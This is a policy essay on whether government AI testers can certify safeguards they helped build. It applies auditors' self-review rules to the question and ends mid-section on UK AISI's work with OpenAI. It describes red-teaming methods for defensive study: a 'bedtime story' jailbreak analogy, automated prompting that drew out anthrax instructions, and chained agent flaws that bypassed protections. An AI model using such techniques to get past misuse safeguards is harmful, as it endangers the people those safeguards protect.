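# The self-review threat when government AI testers help build the safeguards they assess

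## What government AI testers do, and what certifying would add

Government AI testers are state bodies that measure what AI models can do and attack the protections that developers build around them. In the United Kingdom and the United States, these testers have also advised developers on fixing those protections, and in one case a tester helped build one. If such a body later had to certify the protections, it would be partly judging its own work. Auditors call this a self-review threat, the risk that assessors misjudge something because they or their organisation helped produce it. No government tester certifies AI models today, but several proposals call for certification, and the testers are natural candidates to do it.

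### Safeguards, and how testers attack them

Suppose a bakery has a chatbot for both customers and staff. Because it helps the staff, it has the secret gingerbread recipe, but the bakery wants it to answer customers' questions about opening hours and allergies without giving the recipe away. The recipe stands in for dangerous knowledge, and anything the bakery adds to protect it is a misuse safeguard. The bakery can train the model to decline questions about the recipe, which developers call refusal training. It can add a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless, so that the bakery can block or review the harmful ones. It can also monitor the logs and ban customers who keep trying to get the recipe.

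Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission in order to find its faults. Suppose a bakery hires a red-teamer before opening day to test whether its chatbot keeps the recipes secret. The chatbot refuses a direct request for the gingerbread recipe, but reveals it when the red-teamer asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother dictates the recipe to her grandchild. The same trick may fail on the fudge recipe. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it is one method that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden requests in a field (here, most of the bakery's secret recipes), so whoever has it doesn't need to invent a new trick for the next request.

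If the bakery now blocks the bedtime story, it has learned that this trick no longer works, but very little about tricks that nobody has tried yet. The red-teamer is also best placed to say how to block the trick. They might naturally suggest having the classifier read the chatbot's answers as well as the customers' questions, which would be helpful but would also contribute to the design.

A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 describes a red-teaming exercise in which four testers in London asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The team then tells the company what it found, the company attempts a fix, and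 they repeat the process. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team.

### Three testers and their agreements

Davies works for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in November 2023. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it claims to have over 100 technical staff and "priority access" to the leading models. The Indian Express reports that the government has backed it with £360 million (about $480 million), but doesn't say over how many years.

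The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that change. Most of the agreements and bills use the name CAISI, which is also easier to remember.

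CAISI is small and currently unsettled. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lasted only days in April, and his replacement lasted a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from the news site The Information, of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more money and prominence. The reports rest largely on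 unnamed sources, but a center that has stopped publishing is in any case an awkward choice for certification, which consists of making public statements.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a much bigger and older organisation. It is a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear warheads on a budget of more than $20 billion a year, and testing chatbots is a small part of its work. It matters here because its staff know which nuclear questions are dangerous, and because it helped Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build a nuclear classifier under a partnership.

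All of CAISI's and UK AISI's work with developers rests on similar agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) explains that these were memoranda of understanding with no legal force. They gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. From the start, the institute was also to offer the companies feedback on how to make their models safer, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-deployment evaluations in May 2026, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported.

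In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which one team works both to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems.

### What the testers cannot do

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can approve a model, block its release or compel a company to hand it over. The official descriptions suggest this. UK AISI presents itself as a research organisation, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026, lists the agency's work in the field as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices. Neither description mentions licensing.

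Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote in mid-November that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and that only legislation could change this. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CAISI has existed without formal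 authorisation from Congress.

All of this was still true at the start of December 2026. The closest thing to a requirement came in October, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, though a duty to report incidents falls well short of a power to test.

Events in the autumn showed how much UK AISI's access to models before release depends on goodwill. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government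 had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official's explanation that "they're American companies".

Britain had no legal remedy, so it lobbied. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeated the report without confirmation from the White House or the companies, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with persuading Washington. The affair lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. A research institute can tolerate a gap in access of that length, but a certifying institute would have been unable to certify new models while others waited for its approval.

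### A test result, a piece of advice and a certificate

The bakery's red-teamer could write a test result, advice or a certificate. The test result might be "I tried for forty hours and got the gingerbread recipe twice, by these methods," which records what happened to one version of the chatbot in one week. The advice might be "Have the classifier read the answers too." The bakery can ignore this, but if it follows the advice, the red-teamer has helped design the safeguards. A certificate is a formal statement that a model meets a stated requirement, made for others to rely on, such as "This chatbot meets the Confectioners' Guild standard for keeping secrets." A chocolate maker might read it when deciding whether to trust the bakery with recipes of its own. Auditors would call the chocolate maker the relying party, because it cannot check the chatbot and acts on the certificate alone.

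So a certificate takes more than a good test. Somebody has to set the requirement in advance, and somebody has to decide whether the system meets it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the job. It defines an independent verification organisation as a licensed, expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets specified criteria. The organisation issues its findings whether or not they are favourable, and documents the basis for each. Each finding covers one version of a system, under stated uses and conditions, with a list of what the verifier left out. A new version needs a new assessment. On this account, nobody could certify "Claude" or "ChatGPT" as such, or certify a developer for being generally careful.

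Government testers currently produce test results and advice. UK AISI released its test results for Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. CAISI's advice includes ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which it published in October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these practices as voluntary.

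Readers can easily take "the government tested it" to mean "the government passed it". Security experts widely cited the Mythos findings, so some informal reliance on the tests already exists, even though they lack the fixed requirement and the yes-or-no answer that would justify it. A certifier might well also need some information about how the top models are trained and created, which UK AISI's researchers do not receive, according to The Indian Express.

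### Why a treaty would need someone to attest

The strongest case for a certificate comes from international agreements. If states agreed to ban AI help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks, each government would be promising that the models made on its territory have safeguards that work. A certificate could help other governments verify that promise.

Foreign governments could attack the public version of a model themselves. A successful attack would reveal a weakness, but they would learn little from a failed one, because other attacks might still work. Serious testing needs the developer's help. UK AISI says that its evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A foreign government will rarely get those, so it would have to rely on someone else's word.

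The developer's own assurance is the least credible, since the developer wants to sell the model. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," as Sunak put it. Private testing firms can help, but Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the state. Foreign inspectors would need more access than the US government was willing, in September 2026, to let American companies give even Britain. The remaining candidate is the national tester, which already has the staff and a working relationship with developers, and whose government can let it see classified material about weapons. But it belongs to the state whose compliance is in question, which other states would surely notice.

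Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an arrangement that partly answers this last worry. National institutes would do most of the testing. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor and certify each country's regulatory regime, and countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. The international certificate would cover the regime as a whole, while the judgement that a particular safeguard holds would still come largely from the national tester. If that tester had helped build the safeguard, the self-review threat would also affect the international certificate.

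No such treaty exists, and no government issues such a certificate. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI, with Britain acting as an honest broker. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

### How near American law has come

US legislators have come closer to creating a certificate than any diplomat has. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the center's current funding. CAISI would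 have continued to evaluate models and also licensed independent verification organisations to audit the largest developers, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Under that plan, the government tester would license the private verifiers that issue certificates instead of issuing them itself, but it would still be close to the certification decision. Suppose CAISI advises a developer on a classifier, and a private verifier has to assess the same classifier a year later. If the verifier fails the classifier, it contradicts the body that granted its licence.

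Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into eleven bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), also called the FRONTIER AI Act, which was introduced on 23 July. Its number is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for this model, says verifiers would test for "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up.

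The bill is not law. Politico reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the text may change again. Some states have already passed their own audit laws.

Of these proposals, the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to requiring government approval of a model. Developers would have to submit powerful models to the NSA before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Release would then generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, although a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would combine the two roles, because the agency that tells a developer what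 to repair would presumably also judge whether the repair is good enough.

The White House took a different route. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary, and an analysis in the National Law Review stresses how much it leaves open. It puts no federal agency in charge, sets up no government certification, and contains no standard for who counts as an independent auditor. Under its terms, a company could therefore pick an evaluator that had helped design the controls under review.

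Government testers have already faced a simpler kind of conflict of interest, a financial one. Ian Hogarth, the investor who cofounded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. A tester whose staff have helped redesign a safeguard can't remove their conflict by selling something, because they can't undo their past involvement. This raises the question of whether a body that helped improve a safeguard may certify it.

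## The self-review threat and the auditing rules against it

Accountants faced this question long before AI testers did. Suppose the bakery hires an accountant in March to design the spreadsheet that adds up its sales. In December the bakery applies for a loan to buy a second oven, and the bank wants an independent accountant to confirm the year's profits. The bakery asks the same accountant. If her spreadsheet counts gingerbread sales twice, she is less likely than another accountant to notice, because she decided in March that the formula was right. If she does notice, she has to tell the bank that her own work was wrong.

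### How auditors define the threat

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the American standards for government auditing, known as the Yellow Book. Its chapter on conflicts of interest, GAO's *Independence*, defines a self-review threat as the risk that an auditor or audit organisation will not properly evaluate a non-audit service it previously provided, such as consulting, when forming a judgement that matters to the audit.

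The definition requires neither dishonesty nor money. The threat would exist even if the accountant charged the bakery nothing and sincerely wanted the bank to know the truth. It would also exist if a colleague at her firm had designed the spreadsheet, because the definition covers the organisation as well as the individual. But the earlier work has to be relevant to the present judgement. If she had only chosen the shop's curtains, she could audit the sales without reviewing her own work.

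GAO gives four examples of self-review threats. The closest to AI safeguards is an audit organisation that designs or implements a system and then reports on how well the system works. In the others, the organisation prepared the original data behind the records, provided a service that directly affects the information under audit, or has a team member who recently worked for the audited body and had significant influence over the subject of the audit.

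The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that professional bodies adopt. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), for instance, is an edition of the IESBA handbook. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales notes in *objectivity of an engagement quality reviewer* that the IESBA code recognises self-review threats and gives examples of safeguards against them.

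The IESBA code's independence rules cover more than company accounts, which makes them relevant to certification. Accountants use "assurance" for any conclusion that a professional gives so that other people can rely on it, and an audit of accounts is only one kind. IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) lists a separate section, 950, on selling other services to clients who receive assurance other than an audit or review. A certificate for an AI safeguard would resemble this kind of assurance. The code's second volume covers assurance on companies' sustainability reports, mostly for periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 2* (2025).

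### Threats that resemble self-review

Auditors separate self-review from other reasons to doubt an assessor, partly because the remedies differ.

| Threat | Why the judgement may be unsound | Example at the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The assessor helped to produce what they are assessing | The accountant checks totals from a spreadsheet that she designed |
| Self-interest | The assessor gains from a particular verdict | She owns a share of the bakery |
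| Familiarity | The assessor is too close to the people involved | Her brother runs the bakery |
| Advocacy | The assessor has argued the client's case | She spoke for the bakery in a dispute with the tax office |
| Acting as management | The assessor has made the client's decisions | She chooses which suppliers the bakery pays |

If the accountant owns a share of the bakery, she can sell it. If her brother runs the bakery, her firm can send someone else. Neither step helps with the spreadsheet, because her firm would still have made it, so another firm usually has to check it.

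A self-review threat can also lead to a self-interest threat, which is how GAO classes an auditor's discovery of a serious error in its own earlier service. The accountant faces a self-review threat while she overlooks the double-counted gingerbread men, and once she notices them, she also has an interest in keeping quiet. A government tester that charges no fees has less to lose than she does, but it may still care about its reputation and its good relations with the developer.

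Having a colleague check the work can create a familiarity threat. ICAEW explains that the IESBA code now gives the example of a reviewer who has a close relationship with the person whose work they are reviewing. A tester would face this threat if it let one member of its safeguards team certify what another had recommended, especially if the two had spent months attacking models together.

The Yellow Book has no separate category for advocacy, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, restricts it in Rule 2-01, its main independence rule. The 2014 text of that rule, in the SEC's *Qualifications of accountants*, bars an auditor from giving expert opinions to advance a client's interests in court or before a regulator. The auditor may still describe the work it did and explain its conclusions.

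GAO also warns of three threats that matter more to public bodies than to accounting firms, and a tester could face them even if it avoided every self-review threat. Loyalty to a government can produce a bias threat, which a national tester would face if it vouched for its own country's models abroad. Outsiders with the power to change an auditor's findings create an undue influence threat, which critics of CAISI's closeness to the White House have in effect raised. A structural threat comes from the auditor's place inside government, for example when the auditor reports to the officials whose work it audits.

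### Independence in fact and in appearance

Suppose the accountant checks her spreadsheet line by line in December, as though a rival had written it, and finds no errors. Nothing has compromised her professional judgement, so she is independent in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind. But the bank knows only that she designed the spreadsheet and has now declared it sound, so she lacks independence in appearance.

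A person can also appear independent when they aren't. For example, a stranger who has never worked for the bakery may secretly have taken money from its owner.

In the United States, GAO and the SEC both judge whether an auditor appears independent by asking what an informed outsider would conclude. For GAO the outsider is a reasonable and informed third party, and for the SEC it is a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts. Because this outsider is assumed to know the facts, rumours do not count against an auditor and hiding a conflict does not help. GAO treats a threat as unacceptable if it could affect the auditor's judgement or would lead the outsider to conclude that the judgement was compromised, so an auditor can fail the test without proof of actual bias.

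GAO's imaginary outsider may be too well informed to be the right test for AI certificates. That outsider weighs everything relevant that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know. A foreign government reading a certificate about nuclear safeguards would know far less, because some of the facts would be secret, and it might distrust a certificate that the outsider would accept. A certifier that needs foreign governments to believe it might therefore have to meet a stricter standard for appearing independent than an auditor does.

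### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, weeks after it admitted that it had overstated its profits for several years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

The $27 million in consulting fees, often cited as the conflict of interest, by itself points to a self-interest threat rather than a self-review threat. A firm that earns $52 million a year from one client has a reason to keep that client happy. Andersen would still have had much of that reason without the consulting, since the audit alone was worth $25 million.

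Enron made deals with partnerships, some of them run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, that kept debts and losses out of its published accounts. The Powers Report (2002), commissioned by Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on transactions with the LJM and Chewco partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen helped structure some of the deals and decide how Enron should account for them, then audited the accounts in which they appeared. This created a self-review threat because, to object, Andersen's auditors would have had to reject an accounting treatment that their own firm had helped work out.

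Because Andersen had both conflicts at once, we can't determine from the case how much damage each did. The case does show how advice and assessment can become hard to separate when a client wants help with something the auditor must later judge.

### What American law bans

The SEC adopted rules on auditor independence on 21 November 2000, more than a year before Enron's bankruptcy. Those rules covered many of the services that Congress later banned, but with exceptions, according to the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003). For example, an auditor could still keep a client's books in an emergency, and the restrictions on taking over a client's internal audit exempted smaller businesses.

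Enron created pressure for tighter rules. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, petitioned the SEC on 11 December 2001, nine days after the bankruptcy. Congress followed with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. Section 201 of the act bars an accounting firm from providing nine kinds of non-audit service to a company while it audits that company's accounts:

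- bookkeeping and other work on the client's accounting records or financial statements
- the design and implementation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and opinions on whether the terms of a deal are fair
- actuarial services, such as calculating what a pension scheme will owe
- internal audit work that the client outsources
- management functions and human resources
- the work of a broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment bank
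- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
- anything else that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the auditors' regulator, bans by regulation

The firm may sell all of these services to companies it does not audit. It may also sell an audit client other services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. An audit committee is the part of a company's board that oversees the audit, so the act in effect requires approval from someone other than the auditor and the managers.

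Some investors, including CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, urged the SEC to go beyond Congress's list and ban most or all non-audit services for audit clients. The US Chamber of Commerce and the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche preferred a less strict approach. A complete ban would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to argue about which services are harmless, but clients would lose advice from people who already understand their business. The SEC kept to the listed services and clarified their scope. Whether the banned services had made audits worse is a separate, empirical question.

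The SEC's final rules took effect on 6 May 2003. They amended Rule 2-01, which rests on four guiding principles. When the SEC considers a service or relationship, it looks first at whether it:

1. creates a mutual or conflicting interest between the auditor and the client
2. puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work
3. results in the auditor acting as the client's manager or employee
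4. makes the auditor an advocate for the client

The second principle concerns the self-review threat. The SEC adopted a test for when earlier bookkeeping, financial systems, valuation, actuarial and internal audit work counts as part of what the auditor will review. An auditor may provide these services only if it has good grounds to expect that the results "will not be subject to audit procedures", meaning the checks that the auditor performs during the audit.

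The SEC's first draft would have banned auditors from providing bookkeeping, valuations and actuarial work only where they were reasonably likely to audit the results. The SEC reversed that wording to narrow the exception, as it explained in its 2003 release. The rule now presumes that the auditor will check its own work, and a firm that wants to provide one of these services has to show why it won't. It might be able to show this if the service is for a sister company of its client and another firm audits the parent that controls both.

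The bakery's spreadsheet clearly fails this test, because the December audit consists largely of checking the totals it produces. A program that plans delivery van routes would probably pass. The same test applies to AI. If a tester helps build a classifier that the certificate covers, certification involves checking the tester's own work. If the tester instead helps the developer choose locks for its offices, certifying the classifier probably doesn't involve reviewing that advice.

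### The difference between evaluating a control and designing one

The closest thing in accounting to a misuse safeguard is an internal control, a procedure an organisation uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud. The bakery, for example, might bar the person who counts the cash in the till from also recording the total. Auditors have to understand such controls to do their job, much as a red-teamer has to understand a classifier, so auditors often know how to improve the controls.

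The SEC lets auditors use this knowledge to assess how well a client's controls work and to recommend improvements, including improvements to their design. Auditors may not design or implement the controls themselves. The SEC calls the two activities "fundamentally different". It permits the recommendations because better controls make a company's financial reports more reliable and a good audit easier to carry out.

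An auditor may even comment on a system while somebody else is building it. In the SEC's example, a company hires an outside firm to design an inventory control system, and the auditor may give recommendations on the controls the firm has included if the firm asks for them. But if the auditor designs the system that produces the client's financial records and its figures are wrong, the auditor has to report its own firm's mistake, and investors may doubt that it would be willing to do so.

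So the accountant may tell the bakery that one person should count the cash and another record it, but she may not write the procedure, train the staff to follow it and then certify that it works.

A harder case falls between these, where she recommends a procedure in such detail that the bakery copies it word for word. The SEC separates recommendation from design mainly because design involves making decisions, which is a manager's job. Here the bakery made the decision, so she has not acted as its manager, but next December she will be judging her own idea. Leaving the decision to the client removes the threat of acting as management but much less of the self-review threat. The rule is therefore weaker against self-review than its wording suggests, and AI testers who give detailed technical advice would benefit from the same weakness.

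The SEC's rule on actuarial services leaves a similar gap. An auditor may help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind a calculation and advise on which are appropriate, but may not supply the amounts that go into the accounts. If the client follows the advice, the auditor later reviews figures calculated with a method it suggested.

The SEC allows the opposite arrangement, in which the client's own experts do the work and the auditor's experts review it, unless the roles become mixed. An auditor may use its own valuation specialists to check a valuation by the client or an outside specialist, provided that the client or outside specialist, and not the auditor, supplied the expertise behind the recorded figure. The SEC adds that this check may improve the audit. An audit firm may also keep valuation specialists on its staff.

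Repeated checking can also compromise an auditor's independence. A company's internal auditors test its controls throughout the year, so some people regard them as part of the control system. If the outside auditor takes over this work, it becomes part of what it audits. The SEC therefore bans outside auditors from doing a client's internal audit work on accounting controls and financial systems, but permits one-off evaluations of particular items. GAO likewise concludes that an auditor that provides ongoing monitoring of a client's controls loses its independence, and that no safeguard can restore it. By this reasoning, a government tester that attacks every new version of a model before release might become part of the developer's safeguards, even if it never proposes a repair.

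### What the Yellow Book adds for government bodies

The SEC's rules concern accounting firms and their corporate clients. The Yellow Book is a better guide for a government certifier because many of its users are government bodies. Federal inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US departments and agencies, must follow it by law. Other laws require it for audits of federal departments' accounts, and of states, local governments and nonprofits that receive federal awards. Deschutes County's *Audit Committee* (2024), a meeting packet from an Oregon county, includes a copy of the standards that lists these requirements.

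None of the statutes on that list covers testing a private company's AI model, so the Yellow Book does not bind CAISI or UK AISI in that work. But any auditor may adopt it voluntarily, and some outside the United States do. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It changed how audit bodies must manage the quality of their work but kept the earlier definitions of the threats.

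The Yellow Book also distinguishes two kinds of report that readers of AI test results might confuse. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor performs specified checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion. In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether something meets stated criteria. The subject can be a system or process and need not involve money. Government testers' published results look more like an agreed-upon procedures report, and a certificate would look more like an examination report.

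GAO's independence rules for work on computer systems are fairly close to what an AI certifier would need. An auditor loses independence if it designs or develops an IT system that will play a significant role in running the operations under audit, or if it makes more than insignificant changes to an existing system's source code. The rules cover work that relates to the period under audit. A certifier that followed them could report that a classifier misses a certain attack and still assess that classifier, but it could not assess a classifier it had partly written.

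GAO also warns that an auditor who prepares management's plan for correcting the faults the audit found creates a threat of acting as management. The bakery's accountant can report that the till procedure is weak and suggest a better one, but the bakery should draw up its own plan for fixing it. A tester that went through its findings with a developer and wrote the list of fixes might create the same threat, even if the developer's engineers wrote all the code.

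GAO does not count routine advice as a non-audit service, such as when auditors answer questions during an audit, explain technical points or pass on best practices. Such help is typically informal, takes little time and produces no formal report. GAO also generally sees no threat when a government audit body develops standards or criteria for use across government or in certain specified situations, as long as it acts on its own authority or at the request of a body such as a legislature. CAISI's published practices for handling incidents with AI agents would probably qualify, since they are available to everyone. Criteria that a tester wrote for one developer, at that developer's request, would be less likely to qualify.

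When an auditor provides a larger service, GAO requires the client to appoint someone with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the work, evaluate the results and accept responsibility for them. That person need not be able to do the work but should be able to recognise a serious error in it. If the client has nobody suitable, the auditor must conclude that the service impairs its independence. The bakery's owner might manage this oversight with a spreadsheet, but a developer might struggle to judge a nuclear tester's advice if its staff can't see the secret material behind it.

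A government tester can't remove the threat just by putting its advisers and certifiers in different offices. When judging independence, GAO treats all the units of an audit organisation, and any entities under common control, as one body. The SEC likewise counts all of an accounting firm's departments and subsidiaries as part of the firm. GAO still lists keeping the advisers off the audit team as a possible safeguard, along with having an uninvolved auditor review the work or asking another organisation to evaluate it. But separate staff aren't enough for services that always impair independence, such as designing the system under audit.

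Small bodies may lack the staff to separate the roles. The 2024 edition provides for optional quality reviews by people who took no part in the audit. Deschutes County's two-person internal audit office said in meeting slides that it had not done such reviews because "we're both involved in all audits." CAISI is larger, but few of its employees are likely to understand both a particular safeguard and the specialist knowledge it protects, and a developer would want advice from those same people.

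The self-review threat does not automatically end with time. Sarbanes-Oxley imposes a one-year cooling-off period, but it applies when someone who worked on a company's audit takes a senior financial job there. If they do so within the year, the audit firm can't keep the client. The Yellow Book sets no fixed number of years after design work. GAO warns that if auditors design a financial system that will stay in use for many years, their later audits may still not appear independent. A different audit organisation may then need to examine the parts they designed. An AI developer might replace a classifier much sooner than a company replaces its accounting system, so the threat could end sooner, provided the new classifier didn't inherit the old one's design or criteria.

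A statute may require a government auditor to provide a service and also to audit the result, leaving the auditor unable to refuse the work or find an adequate safeguard against the self-review threat. GAO then requires the auditor to disclose the threat and modify its statement that it followed the Yellow Book. The NSA could be in this position under Gottheimer's bill. Disclosure would let those relying on the NSA's verdict discount it, but would not give them a second opinion.

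## Where finding faults ends and building the safeguard begins

The SEC lets an auditor evaluate a client's controls but not design them. That distinction is easy to apply when an assessor visits only once. But AI testers often work with a developer for months, and much of what they do in that time is not clearly either testing or design. Suppose the bakery's red-teamer discovers the bedtime-story trick in March and keeps working with the bakery until the chatbot goes live in June. The table lists the ways the red-teamer could become involved, roughly from least to most.

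| Involvement | What the red-teamer does | What a leak in July could show about their work |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Spends 40 hours trying to get recipes and records the results | The test missed a trick |
| Reporting a fault | Tells the bakery that the bedtime story works | The test missed a trick, or nothing if the bakery botched the repair |
| Recommending a repair | Suggests that the classifier read the chatbot's answers too | The suggestion was poor |
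| Retesting in repeated rounds | Tries again every week as the bakery makes changes | Several tests missed a trick, and the bakery relied on them |
| Shaping the design | Works out with the bakery's programmer how the classifier should work | The design was flawed |
| Supplying the criteria | Writes the definition of a leak that the classifier enforces | Possibly nothing, because the definition may not count it as a leak |

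The right-hand column roughly measures the self-review threat, which grows the more a bad result reflects on the assessor's own earlier work. A red-teamer who only reported the bedtime story loses nothing by announcing in June that the bakery's repair failed. If they had suggested the repair, the same announcement would embarrass them. The threat is greater if they wrote the criteria, because a mistake in the criteria can hide the failure. If their definition of a failure covers only complete recipes, a chatbot that reveals everything except the ginger passes.

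The order is only rough. A tester can write criteria without attacking anything, and a single detailed recommendation may involve a tester more deeply than ten weeks of retesting without comment. Co-development is work in which the tester goes beyond reporting faults and supplies part of the safeguard's design, criteria or validation (the evidence that it works). Shaping the design and supplying the criteria always count as co-development, but recommending and retesting count only sometimes.

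### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

The simplest documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. In July 2025, OpenAI and CAISI were trying out a new kind of collaboration on the security of AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand how the system was put together, and the team then attacked the released version.

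CAISI found two new flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought that the flaws were useless to attackers, because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. It then found that it could get around those protections by combining the flaws with another type of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial doubt to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.)

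This was ordinary product security. The flaws endangered users, whereas a misuse safeguard protects other people from what a user might do. But the division of labour would be the same for a misuse safeguard. CAISI tested and reported, OpenAI made the repair, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI proposed it. Under the SEC's line, this is clearly evaluation. Learning how the system worked didn't make CAISI its designer, and OpenAI finished the repair in one business day, which left little time to design anything together.

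CAISI also corrected its own first judgement, which is reassuring in a body that might one day certify. But the correction was easy because it turned two minor findings into a major one, and a tester gets no such reward for admitting that its advice was bad.

### UK AISI and OpenAI

UK AISI's work with OpenAI went much further. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, to find universal jailbreaks. It continued through the release of both products in July and August.

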